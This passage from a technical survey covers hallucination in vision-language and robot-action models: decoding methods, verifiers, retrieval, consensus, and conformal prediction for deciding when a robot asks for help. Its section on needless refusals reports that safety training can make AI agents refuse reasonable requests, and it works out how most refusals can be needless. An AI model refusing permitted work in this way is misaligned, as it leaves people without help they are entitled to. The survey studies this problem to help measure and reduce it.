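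The addition may have the same side effect as VCD's cut-off. For LLaVA-1.5, ONLY adds three times the second set of scores to the first. If the two sets are identical, this multiplies every score by four and turns a 70:30 choice between two answers into roughly 97:3, which makes sampling almost greedy. Wan and colleagues sample by default, so their reported 3.14% advantage over earlier methods on POPE may be partly due to this effect.

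*Toward More Reliable Multimodal Systems* (Wan, 2025) describes DeGF, a method at the other extreme. It has an image generator draw the model's first answer, then uses the drawing to check and correct that answer.

The measurements below come from different models and hardware, so each is comparable only with its own baseline.

| Method | Extra work | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | A second pass | 0.35 images described per second, down from 0.70 |
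| DeGF | Image generation and more passes | About 4 times the cost of ordinary decoding |
| 3D-VCD | A second pass, in the same batch | 2.5 seconds per question, up from 2 |
| CAG, same policy | A second pass, in parallel | 127 ms per stretch of movement, up from 80; memory unchanged at 8.5 GB |
| CAG, separate model | A second model, in parallel | 133 ms, up from 80; memory 16.5 GB, up from 8.5 |
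| ONLY | One extra attention layer | 1.07 times the time; almost no extra memory |
| CIPHER | A projection in some layers | No measurable slowdown |
| STAR | A running average in some layers | 3.3% more delay |

Some of the computation happens before the robot starts. CIPHER has to generate its 25,000 images, and training CAG's separate model took one to three hours on eight H100 processors. The 3D-VCD figure is an average. A separate measurement in the same paper gave about 3.8 seconds for simple scenes and 6.7 seconds for rooms with 50 objects.

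CAG adds a delay of about 50 ms, which is modest because it occurs once every 15 steps of movement. The separate model needs an extra 8 GB of memory, which could be a bigger obstacle on a robot that has to carry its own computer.

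## Using outside information to constrain or check a decision

Most of the methods so far change the model or how it generates its output. A designer can also add information from outside the model, such as an object detector's list of what is in the kitchen, similar cases from a database, or the output of a simulator or a second model.

Outside information can be used before or after the model decides. If the detector's list is in the prompt, the model may account for the missing dishwasher in its plan, but it can also ignore the list, as many models did in the HEAL experiments. After the model proposes a decision, a verifier (a program, model or simulator) can accept or reject it. A verifier can block the step "open the dishwasher" regardless of why the model proposed it, but it catches only the errors it tests for, and the robot still needs a plan after a rejection.

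### Weighting each skill by its chance of success

SayCan, an early Google system for robots, uses outside information while choosing each step. For each skill, it multiplies the probability that a language model gives to the skill as the next line of the plan by the skill's estimated chance of success in the robot's current situation. The estimate comes from a separately trained value function. SayCan carries out the skill with the highest product and then chooses again, until the language model predicts that the task is finished.

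Suppose the robot is holding the knives in the kitchen with no dishwasher. With invented numbers, the next choice could look like this:

| Next skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the dishwasher | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Open the drawer | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Tell the owner there is a problem | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |

The language model alone would choose the dishwasher. The low chance of success rules that out, so the robot opens the drawer. Opening the drawer is feasible, but it isn't what the owner asked for, and the robot doesn't report the problem even though it has a skill for that. Multiplying the scores removes impossible steps but doesn't test whether the remaining ones help carry out the instruction.

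The method also depends on the value function being accurate. If the function scored a steel-fronted cupboard as if it were a dishwasher and gave a 50% chance of success, the product would be 0.30 and the robot would try to open the dishwasher after all.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), which introduced SayCan, notes that the system inherits the language model's limitations and biases. It also reports that switching to a better language model, with no other change, improved the robot's performance. Like contrastive decoding, SayCan needs access to the model's token probabilities.

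### Showing the model similar cases

Retrieval looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt. Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models*, used it to identify hazards in photos of building sites. Their system works in four steps:

1. An image encoder finds the five most similar photos in a database of 1,040, each with notes on its hazards.
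2. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, examines the new photo alongside those notes. Its prompt tells it to report a hazard only if it can identify a risky behavior, an unsafe physical condition and a failure of safety controls.
3. If it confirms a hazard, the system looks up the relevant safety regulations.
4. A language model writes the report.

The study compared nine versions on 260 other photos with 421 labelled hazards. A hazard claim counts as unsupported if the photo shows none of the required signs of that hazard.

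| Version | Unsupported share of reported hazards | Real hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 65.8% |
| Structured prompt | 34.2% | 70.3% |
| Majority of five answers | 27.8% | 72.4% |
| Regulations retrieved first | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| Second pass to check the answer | 18.5% | 70.6% |
| Three-part rule, no retrieval | 8.1% | 86.1% |
| Similar photos, no rule | 4.3% | 89.8% |
| Similar photos and rule | 1.0% | 89.9% |
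| Full system, including the report | 6.1% | 89.6% |

Similar photos helped far more than regulations did, probably because a regulation describes a hazard without showing what it looks like. The full system also helped models other than GPT-4V, reducing the unsupported share from 44.9% to 4.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 62.3% to 11.2% for LLaVA-1.6.

In the last two rows, the share of unsupported claims rose from 1.0% to 6.1% because the language model writing the report sometimes added hazards that the previous step hadn't confirmed. Checking an intermediate answer doesn't stop later steps from adding unsupported claims.

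With the second pass, the share of real hazards found rose from 65.8% to 70.6%, even though the prompt allowed the model to remove hazards but not to add any. The model may have added some anyway. The three-part rule is also only an instruction in a prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the system reports a fall hazard while stating that it observed no unsafe behavior, which seems to break the rule. A program that counted the three kinds of evidence could have enforced it.

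Retrieving more cases doesn't always reduce unsupported claims. With one similar photo, 68.5% of the hazards had a relevant precedent, and 8.9% of the claims were unsupported. With five, coverage rose to 89.8% and unsupported claims fell to 6.1%. With 20, coverage reached 97.1%, but unsupported claims rose to 8.0%. The additional photos were weaker matches, and the model sometimes copied their hazards into its answer.

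The method may do worse on a new building site than these results suggest. Orooje and colleagues made sure that no scene appeared in both the database and the test set, but the photos in both came from the same three collections. The model may also have learned from the retrieved notes which hazards the annotators tended to label, which would improve its score without improving its vision.

The system found 77.2% of the hazards in blurred photos, compared with 93.5% in photos without blur, darkness or obstruction. If a system reports only what it can confirm, an empty report on a blurred photo doesn't mean the site is safe.

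The full system took 3.62 seconds per photo, compared with 2.12 for the plain prompt. Searching the database took less than 0.1 seconds, and GPT-4V spent most of the rest reasoning and writing the report. These reports advise a safety manager, so the study provides evidence about advice rather than actions.

### Returning the error to the planner

A verifier that only rejects a plan leaves the model to guess what was wrong. Counterexample-guided synthesis, a method from software verification, returns a specific failure instead. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning*, adapted it to language models:

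1. A person describes the task in ordinary language.
2. The language model proposes a plan and also translates the task into formal constraints.
3. A constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, checks the plan.
4. If the plan fails, the system adds the failure to the prompt and the model tries again.

In the puzzles, a robot arm restacks blocks. In one, block 4 sits on block 1, which sits on block 6. If the model plans to lift block 4, put it down and then pick up block 6, the third step fails because block 1 is still on top of block 6.

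The system can reject the whole plan as invalid, which rules out only that plan. Or it can return the first three steps and report that no plan starting with them can work, which rules out every continuation. In the kitchen, the second kind of feedback would exclude all plans that start by opening the dishwasher.

Checking a plan is usually much faster than finding one, so the language model can propose plans for a solver to check. Jha and colleagues describe the resulting plans as provably correct, but the proof covers only the formal description of the task. If that description wrongly includes a dishwasher, a plan to open it will pass the solver's check.

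Such mistakes are easy to make. One of the paper's sample problems lists all six blocks in a tower as clear, meaning that nothing is on top of them, when only the top block is. A solver that used this description could let the arm pull a block out of the middle.

A robot also has to get its description of the scene from cameras, whereas a block puzzle provides the starting position. The model must then act on the feedback, but in HEAL, one model's plans for unrelated scenes kept about four in ten absent objects even after the feedback named them.

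*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) moves the check earlier. Its language model writes a program to guide a conventional planner's search, instead of writing each plan. A verifier tests the program on training tasks, stops at the first violation and returns that violation so the program can be repaired. The planner can reuse the program, which could save time later, but passing the training tasks doesn't guarantee that the program will work on new ones.

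### Choosing by consensus

Often there is no formal description to check against. One alternative is to ask several models and trust what they agree on. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Long, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for descriptions of traffic scenes.

Their method converts each description into a vector that represents its meaning and stacks the vectors into a matrix M. It then splits the matrix into two parts:

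M = R + E

R keeps the few main patterns that account for at least 95% of the variation in M, and E contains what is left over. Each description's score is the length of its row in E, so a description that fits the shared patterns badly scores high. The system uses the description with the lowest score.

The test used 300 driving scenes and three small models. The images were compressed and the sampling was made more random to provoke more hallucinations. The method was compared with debate, in which the models read one another's descriptions and revise their own over two rounds.

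| Method | Descriptions with no hallucination | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one description | 71% to 80% | Not reported |
| One model, best-ranked of ten | 73% to 81% | Not reported |
| Three models, debate | 79% to 82% | 1.72 to 2.56 s |
| Three models, ranking | 87% | 0.84 s |

Ranking was 51% to 67% faster than debate because each model processes the image only once. It beat the best debate result by five percentage points, or about 15 scenes. Ranking descriptions from a single model helped much less, with gains of one to seven points, perhaps because one model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

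Different models can share mistakes too. Long and colleagues acknowledge that if every model hallucinates the same object, neither ranking nor debate can correct it. A simple majority vote shows how much this matters. Say each of three models reports a nonexistent dishwasher in 20% of kitchens. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong in:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10% of kitchens

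If they all make the mistake in the same kitchens, the vote is wrong in 20%, and the two extra models add nothing. The actual error rate is probably somewhere in between. Models that learned from similar web images are likely to have similar expectations about what a kitchen contains.

Scoring by consensus can also penalize a correct description. If only one of the three models detects a pedestrian behind a parked van, its description will differ from the others and may get a worse score. The accuracy measure wouldn't reveal this because it ignores omissions and counts any description without a false statement as correct, even though missing a pedestrian is a worse error for a car than reporting one who isn't there.

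The test only covered descriptions, and no car acted on them. Even 0.84 seconds is a long time in traffic, since a car at 50 km/h travels almost 12 meters in that time.

### How many tries a long plan needs

Soh and Lim offer a more general account of what a verifier can achieve. They start with a policy that has no verifier and must choose T actions in a row. An action makes progress if it is physically valid and the goal is still reachable in the remaining steps. The chance that the whole sequence succeeds is at most:

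γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γ_T

Each γ is the policy's best chance of choosing such an action with a given number of steps left. If every γ is 0.86, a 20-step plan succeeds at most 0.86²⁰ ≈ 5% of the time, and a 40-step plan at most 0.24%.

Generating longer stretches of movement leaves fewer choices to make, but each is harder to get right. Soh and Lim therefore expect an intermediate length to work best.

Now add a verifier. The system proposes a complete plan, the verifier accepts or rejects it, and the robot carries out the first plan that passes. If none passes after q tries, the robot abstains. Two limits then apply:

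share of tasks ending in a bad plan ≤ q × ε

share of tasks ending in abstention ≤ (1 − cρ₁) × (1 − cρ₂) × … × (1 − cρ_q)

- ε is the highest chance that the verifier accepts an invalid plan.
- c is the lowest chance that it accepts a valid one.
- ρⱼ is the share of valid plans among the proposals on try j, given that the system gets that far.

Allowing more tries makes abstention less likely but raises the chance of accepting an invalid plan. If the verifier accepts 0.1% of invalid plans and the designer wants at most 1% of tasks to end in an invalid plan, the system can make up to 0.01/0.001 = 10 tries per task.

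Ten tries may not be enough to find a valid plan. If 5% of proposals are valid and the verifier accepts 90% of those, each independent try has a 4.5% chance of producing a valid plan that passes. After ten tries, the robot abstains in about 0.955¹⁰ ≈ 63% of tasks.

The 1% limit also covers all tasks, including those in which the robot does nothing. Among the plans it does carry out, the share of bad ones is higher:

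(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 2%

This happens because invalid proposals are 19 times as common as valid ones, so even a very selective verifier lets some through.

Feedback can change this considerably. Suppose each rejection teaches the planner enough to double the share of valid proposals:

| Try | Valid proposals | Chance that a valid plan passes on this try | Chance of still having no plan |
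|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 86.9% |
| 3 | 20% | 18% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 40% | 36% | 45.6% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 12.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 90% | 1.3% |

Six tries reduce abstention to about 1.3%, and the limit on bad plans is only 0.6%. If the tries were independent, it would take about 95 to get abstention that low. By then, about 2% of tasks would end in a bad plan, twice the rate the designer wanted.

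The advantage of feedback grows with the length of the plan. Going from 20 to 40 steps makes valid plans about 20 times as rare, so independent sampling needs about 20 times as many tries. If each round of feedback doubles the share of valid plans, feedback needs four or five extra rounds.

Feedback can double the share of valid plans by ruling out many invalid ones at once. If 5% of proposed plans are valid and half of all proposals start by opening a dishwasher that isn't there, discarding that half raises the valid share to 10%. Jha and colleagues' solver is useful here because it can return the steps that caused the failure.

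Assuming that the valid share keeps doubling is optimistic, though, because each doubling requires removing a larger fraction of the invalid proposals. Going from 5% to 10% means removing about 53% of them, while going from 40% to 80% means removing about 83%. Soh and Lim prove what follows if feedback multiplies the valid share, but they don't measure whether any robot planner's feedback does so.

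A designer can also check shorter sequences. With the same γ of 0.86, up to 47% of five-step sequences are valid, compared with 5% of 20-step ones. Checking after every five steps therefore wastes far fewer proposals, provided the verifier can detect whether the goal is still reachable after each check.

The assumption most likely to fail is that ε applies to every invalid plan. A verifier might accept 0.1% of invalid plans on average but nearly all of those that treat a certain steel-fronted cupboard as a dishwasher. More tries then give the planner more chances to produce one of those plans, and the 1% limit no longer holds. As with consensus, a verifier can't correct mistakes it shares with the planner.

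The calculation also applies to an impossible task. In the kitchen with no dishwasher, no plan is valid, so the robot should abstain. With a 0.1% false-acceptance rate on each of ten independent tries, it does so about 99% of the time.

### Selecting among a robot's proposed movements

Several teams have used verifiers with vision-language-action (VLA) models. The VLA model generates several movements for the same image and instruction, the verifier scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one.

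*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) added a 7-billion-parameter verifier to OpenVLA. The system samples a few movements, fits a normal distribution to them and draws 16 candidates from it, which takes less compute than running the policy 16 times. To train the verifier, the researchers had a robot policy propose movements for situations from recorded demonstrations. In each pair of proposals, the one closer to the human operator's actual movement counted as better, which gave 20 million comparisons without human labelling.

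On four unfamiliar tasks with a real robot arm, success rose from 14 to 24 of 40 attempts (35% to 60%). In one task, putting a banana in a yellow basket, OpenVLA alone never succeeded because it confused the two yellow objects. Sampling and checking took about 650 ms per action, which Kwok and colleagues say may be too slow for tasks that need rapid control.

A verifier can also make a robot worse. V-GPS, an earlier one, lowered OpenVLA's success on the same tasks from 35% to 30%.

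Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, show that a verifier can be much smaller. Theirs, called HDH, has about 845,000 parameters and chooses between two proposals from π0.5. To train it, they had the robot attempt each task, then labeled every movement in the attempt as good if the attempt succeeded and bad if it failed. These labels are crude, since a failed attempt can contain many good movements.

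The table shows results on four simulated tasks. The times are medians for each choice of movement and include the simulator's own delay.

| How the system chooses | Success | Time per choice |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no choice | 78.8% | 681 ms |
| Random choice between two | 77.5% | 692 ms |
| HDH without recent history | 80.3% | 716 ms |
| HDH | 82.3% | 718 ms |
| GPT-6 Astra as verifier | No higher than HDH | 7,403 ms |
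| GPT-5 as verifier | No higher than HDH | 27,674 ms |

Choosing at random is a good control because it shows that a second proposal doesn't help unless something selects the better one. The general-purpose models were far too slow for this use. An attempt can involve up to 65 choices, which would take about eight minutes with GPT-6 Astra and half an hour with GPT-5, compared with 47 seconds for HDH.

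The gain was much larger on a real arm, where success rose from 44.7% to 67.3% with 50 attempts per task:

| Task | Without HDH | With HDH |
|---|---|---|
| Put a soft toy on a plate | 64% | 94% |
| Take a cube out of a drawer and close it | 38% | 52% |
| Put a strawberry in a closet and close the door | 32% | 56% |

The difference on the drawer task could be due to chance, but the overall gain is unlikely to be. Hsieh and colleagues noticed that the policy alone sometimes closed the gripper before it reached the toy, whereas with HDH the arm kept approaching before the gripper closed. They didn't break down the delay on the real robot.

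Soh and Lim's multiplication may explain why choosing between two movements helps so much. If an attempt takes 50 choices, raising the chance that each choice is good from 98.4% to 99.2% raises overall success from about 45% to 67%.

HDH has to be trained separately for each task, and the real-robot version used 150 recorded attempts. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) avoids this by choosing the movement in which the policy is most confident. In a small simulated comparison, this did about as well as RoboMonkey's verifier and took less time, although the comparison left out RoboMonkey's method of generating extra candidates. Relying on confidence is risky if the policy is confidently wrong, as it may be when it follows a visual shortcut.

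*VeriSpace* (2026) trains its verifier to judge whether a movement fits the geometry of the scene and whether it brings the robot closer to the goal. These two judgments match Soh and Lim's distinction between action and plan hallucinations more closely than a single prediction of success does.

HDH and RoboMonkey pick the highest-scoring movement even if every candidate is bad. HDH's verifier doesn't receive the instruction; the system uses keywords in the instruction to select the verifier for the task. If someone asked for a soft toy that wasn't on the table, HDH would still choose one of its two candidate movements. HDH's score is a predicted chance of success, so a designer could make the robot stop when both scores are low. But the verifier learned from attempts at feasible tasks, so its scores may be unreliable when the task is impossible.

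## Deciding when to ask for help or refuse

A low verifier score can make a robot stop, but the designer still has to decide how low the score must be and what the robot does next. The threshold should be high enough to keep the robot from carrying out bad plans, but not so high that it stops too often to be useful.

### Four responses to doubt

When the owner wants the knives in a dishwasher that isn't there, the robot has four options:

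- **Proceed:** reach for a dishwasher door anyway.
- **Substitute:** put the knives in a drawer.
- **Ask:** find out where the knives should go.
- **Refuse:** report that there is no dishwasher and leave the knives alone.

The right choice depends on why the robot is unsure. If an object is absent, the robot should first search everywhere the object could plausibly be, as in VLN-NF, and then report the problem and ask. Substituting without asking is risky because the robot has to guess the purpose of the instruction. For example, a drawer is fine for clean knives but not for dirty ones.

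If the instruction is ambiguous, the robot should ask, unless the difference doesn't matter to the user. For example, someone who asks for a soda may be equally happy with either of the two on the table.

If the robot can't tell whether a steel door belongs to a dishwasher or a cupboard, it should look again from closer up before asking its owner. The owner can clarify an instruction, but from another room they may not know which door the camera is pointing at. If a second look doesn't help, the robot should ask, or refuse if nobody can answer and a mistake would be dangerous.

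Tests often treat asking for help and refusing as the same response. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) separates five reasons to abstain, including ambiguous references and false presuppositions, but its prompts only let the model answer or abstain. In Yeke and colleagues' benchmark, offering to do something else counted as abstaining, so a robot could pass by announcing that it would use a drawer instead.

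Even so, the six main models abstained on only 41.3% of instructions with an absent object and 2.6% of those with an ambiguous one, where a question would have been most useful. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of all instructions with reasoning off and 9.8% at the highest setting.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Instead of leaving the choice to the model, a designer can use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold for asking from held-out examples. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, brought it to robot planning with a system called KnowNo:

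1. A language model reads a description of the scene and proposes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, which gives a probability for each letter. Comparing letters avoids a bias against longer sentences, which tend to have lower probabilities.
3. For each held-out example, a person marks the right option. The example's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to that option, so a high score means the model did badly.
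4. With n examples and an allowed error rate ε, the system sorts the scores and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
5. In a new situation, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.7, the system keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3.

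Now the owner says "put the knives away", and the model gives these probabilities (with four options instead of five to keep it short):

| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put them in the knife block | 0.48 | Yes |
| Put them in the drawer | 0.35 | Yes |
| Put them in the cupboard | 0.12 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks whether the owner wants the block or the drawer. If the block had a probability of 0.75, it would be the only option left and the robot would go ahead.

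This works if the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, because its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the original scores, which is when the system keeps the right option.

The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model leads to more requests for help. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases and Google's PaLM-2L in 67%, but both met the target.

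A plan with several steps needs a stricter rule, because each step adds a chance of error. KnowNo therefore scores a whole plan by its worst step, so the 90% applies to the entire plan. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later method for language-model planners, also scores a mission by its worst step.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is that the kept options include the right one at least 90% of the time, averaged over new situations and over possible sets of calibration examples.

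This average can hide low rates on some requests. If 80% of requests are clear, and the set contains the right option for 97.5% of those but only 60% of the rest, the overall rate is still 90%.

The true rate also depends on which 99 examples are used. It usually falls between about 83% and 95%, so an unlucky set can miss the target. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by using 400 examples and a stricter threshold, which gives 99% confidence that the true rate meets the target.

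Even with the guarantee, the robot can be right less than 90% of the time when it acts alone. Suppose it asks for help in two thirds of situations and the right option is missing from 10% of all sets. If each of those sets contains only one option, a wrong one, the robot is wrong in 30% of the situations where it doesn't ask.

For hallucination, the most serious problem is that the calibration examples may differ from the situations the robot encounters in deployment. Suppose all 99 calibration examples come from kitchens with dishwashers. In a kitchen without one, the model might still give "open the dishwasher" a probability of 0.85. Only that option passes the threshold, so the robot proceeds without asking for help. Conformal prediction can account for confident hallucinations only if the calibration examples include them about as often as they occur in deployment.

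The model may also fail to propose the right step. In that case, "an option not listed here" counts as the right answer, and if it passes the threshold, a person can supply the missing step. Without that option, the set couldn't contain the right answer at any threshold.

KnowNo also assumes that the description of the scene is correct, that the robot can carry out the chosen step and that people answer correctly. Its planner was a text-only language model, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors such as an object detector reporting a nonexistent dishwasher.

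### How often KnowNo asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target of 75%. The other worked in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, and some of its instructions were ambiguous or potentially unsafe. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least likely until their total probability passes a cut-off.

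| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

The plans met both targets. In the kitchen, task completion was nine points below the target because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

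Asking nearly doubled success with the toy food, but the robot asked at least once in 92% of the trials. Without help, its plan was wrong in only 59%. So in roughly a third of the trials, it probably asked even though its first choice was right. Some of these questions were still justified, because the preference was ambiguous and the first choice would have been a lucky guess.

### Extending the method to images and movements

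*Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025), a study of robots that have to recognize rooms, found that simply prompting a vision-language model to list all the plausible answers was less accurate than conformal prediction. This was partly because the model favored the first few choices.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, apply conformal prediction to movements the robot can make. A policy proposes ten movements, a learned simulator predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. A second model then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above". If only one movement passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take over and correct the movement, then learns from the correction.

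This covers a case that KnowNo leaves out, where the plan is correct but the robot lacks the skill. But the guarantee holds only if the descriptions are accurate. If the first model describes a block going into the left hole when it went into the right one, the threshold can't fix the error.

The model's raw probabilities were also overconfident. In one case, the instruction was to put a block in the hole on the person's dominant-hand side. When every proposed movement used the right-hand hole, the model strongly favored that option, even though the person could have been left-handed. Yuan and colleagues got better results by having the model first list what the person might mean, then rate the movements under each meaning. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning often made the robot ask for help almost every time.

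In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) calibrate on completed tasks instead. Their system, R2-VLA, predicts how far the proposed movement is from what an expert would do and hands control to the expert if the prediction exceeds a threshold.

The threshold for asking for help or refusing is chosen by running whole tasks with each candidate value and counting the failures. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 20%, and one candidate fails in 10 of 100 runs. If its true failure rate were 20%, there would be only about a 0.6% chance of 10 or fewer failures, so it probably meets the target. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the test gets stricter. With ten candidates and a total error allowance of 10%, this chance must be at most 1% for each candidate. The candidate with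 10 failures still passes, but one with 11 (a 1.3% chance) would not.

The table shows average results on four groups of simulated tasks.

| Vision-language-action model | Success, no help | Success, R2-VLA | Decisions made by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

R2-VLA met its target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group, although some targets were as low as 35%. When π0-FAST called the expert equally often but at random, it reached only 65.5%, so most of its gain came from the timing of the calls.

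The expert was another trained policy that responded immediately, and it still needed to make almost half of π0-FAST's decisions. If a person had to make that many decisions, they would be close to operating the robot by remote control. The system also has no way to refuse, so a request for an absent object would go to the expert.

### Signals of a likely mistake

Conformal prediction can turn almost any signal into a threshold, but a poor signal produces many needless requests for help. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) show this with π0-FAST on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. They measured the entropy of the model's action tokens and set a conformal threshold intended to miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help.

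The threshold caught 82% of those steps, as intended, but only 32% of its requests for help were justified. A small classifier that used the whole sequence of uncertainty measurements caught 78%, and 80% of its requests were justified. However, a person had to judge every step of the recorded runs to train the classifier.

Token probabilities are also weak detectors of hallucination in image descriptions. Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs*, tested them on 1,400 statements from LLaVA's descriptions. They report AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated statement as more suspicious than a random true one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

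| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| LLaVA's token probabilities | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Asking LLaVA whether the statement is true | 0.63 |
| Asking a different model, PaliGemma | 0.76 |

One likely reason is that a token's probability depends heavily on how predictable the wording is. When Azachi and colleagues ran the same text through LLaVA without the image, the new probabilities had an average correlation of 0.74 with the originals. A familiar phrase about a dishwasher can therefore get a high probability even if the kitchen in the image doesn't have one.

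Other detectors look for signs of hallucination in a model's internal vectors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) found that one leading detector, ReDeEP, had largely learned to recognize which task an answer came from. It reached an AUC of 0.73 on a mixture of three writing tasks, but no more than 0.64 on any one of them. In one task, turning structured data into text, 86% of the answers contained hallucinations. A rule that flagged every answer from that task and nothing else scored 0.71 on the mixture.

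Dubanowska and colleagues then tested several detectors on a different dataset from the one used to develop them. A simple classifier fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and the others scored between 0.48 and 0.55. These tests used text-only models, so they don't show that detectors for images or actions would do as badly on new data. But a robot's designer should probably expect them to until a test in new homes shows otherwise.

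However, Karli and colleagues' classifiers, which were trained on data from a real robot arm, also worked fairly well in a simulator with different tasks and a differently tuned version of π0-FAST. The best one performed nearly as well as a classifier trained in the simulator. These classifiers used token uncertainty rather than internal vectors, and they predicted when the robot would stop making progress, a broader target than hallucination.

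### What robots do with impossible instructions

Vision-language-action (VLA) models usually have no built-in way to ask or refuse, so a tester has to judge their response from their movements. Hou and colleagues' benchmark, ConflictVLA-Bench, does this for four kinds of conflict. The percentages are averages across the eight models and show how often the robot completed the original task anyway:

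- The instruction contradicts itself (69.9%).
- It names an object that isn't there (64.3%).
- It misdescribes where something is (51.0%).
- It asks for something physically impossible (46.6%).

The next table gives each model's results across all four kinds. The last column shows how much less the robot moved than in a normal run, so a robot that stopped immediately would score close to 100%.

| Model | Success, valid instruction | Original task completed despite conflict | Reduction in movement |
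|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 27.6% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 8.0% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 9.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 10.1% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 13.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 6.7% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 6.9% |

When the instruction named an absent object, the robot completed the original task by substituting the object it knew from training. Substitution isn't always bad, since if someone asks for the bowl on the left and the only bowl is on the right, most people would want the robot to bring it. But these robots probably weren't reasoning about what the person wanted, because they also completed most of the tasks whose instructions contradicted themselves.

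The benchmark doesn't report how often robots adapted sensibly or stopped. The small reductions in movement suggest that stopping early was uncommon, although individual runs varied a lot.

When prompted to check the premises first, OpenVLA completed the original task 5.4 percentage points less often under conflict, but its success on valid instructions fell by 20.2 points. For π0-FAST, the drops were 20.8 and 38.8 points. Because the prompt disrupted valid tasks more than conflicting ones, its effect can't count as successful refusal.

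### Needless refusals and the burden on people

Yeke and colleagues' benchmark contains no reasonable requests, so it can't measure how often a robot refuses them. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that use tools, calls needless refusal an equally severe problem and cites evidence that safety training can cause it.

Even a low rate of needless refusal matters because most requests are reasonable. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests are impossible, and a robot declines 90% of those and 10% of the reasonable ones. It declines 4.5 impossible requests and 9.5 reasonable ones, so about two thirds of its refusals are needless. Designers therefore need to measure abstention on both kinds of request, in roughly the proportions that occur in use.

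The number and timing of questions also matter. Karli and colleagues' classifier asked for help 0.7 times per successful run on average. A version trained only on whether each run succeeded asked 0.1 times, but in failed runs its first request came at about step 8 instead of step 6. The second version is less annoying but leaves less time to prevent an accident.

Answering "left or right?" takes a person a few seconds, while taking control of an arm requires equipment and attention. In Yuan and colleagues' cup task, people had to intervene in about 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement between several policies triggered the request. But the researchers counted each question as one step, however long the person took to answer, so the 6% is a poor measure of how often the robot interrupted someone.

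People also have to prepare the calibration data. Labeling KnowNo's 400 examples took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. R2-VLA can add the expert's corrections to its memory, which reduced later requests for help. But each update changes the robot's behavior and so requires new calibration runs.

Frequent questions could also weaken the guarantee, which assumes that people answer correctly. Someone who gets many needless questions may start approving the first option without reading it. If a robot asks in 67% of tasks, as KnowNo did in the kitchen, and people answer wrongly 10% of the time, the share of correct plans could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points.

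## What each stage costs and how to choose between them

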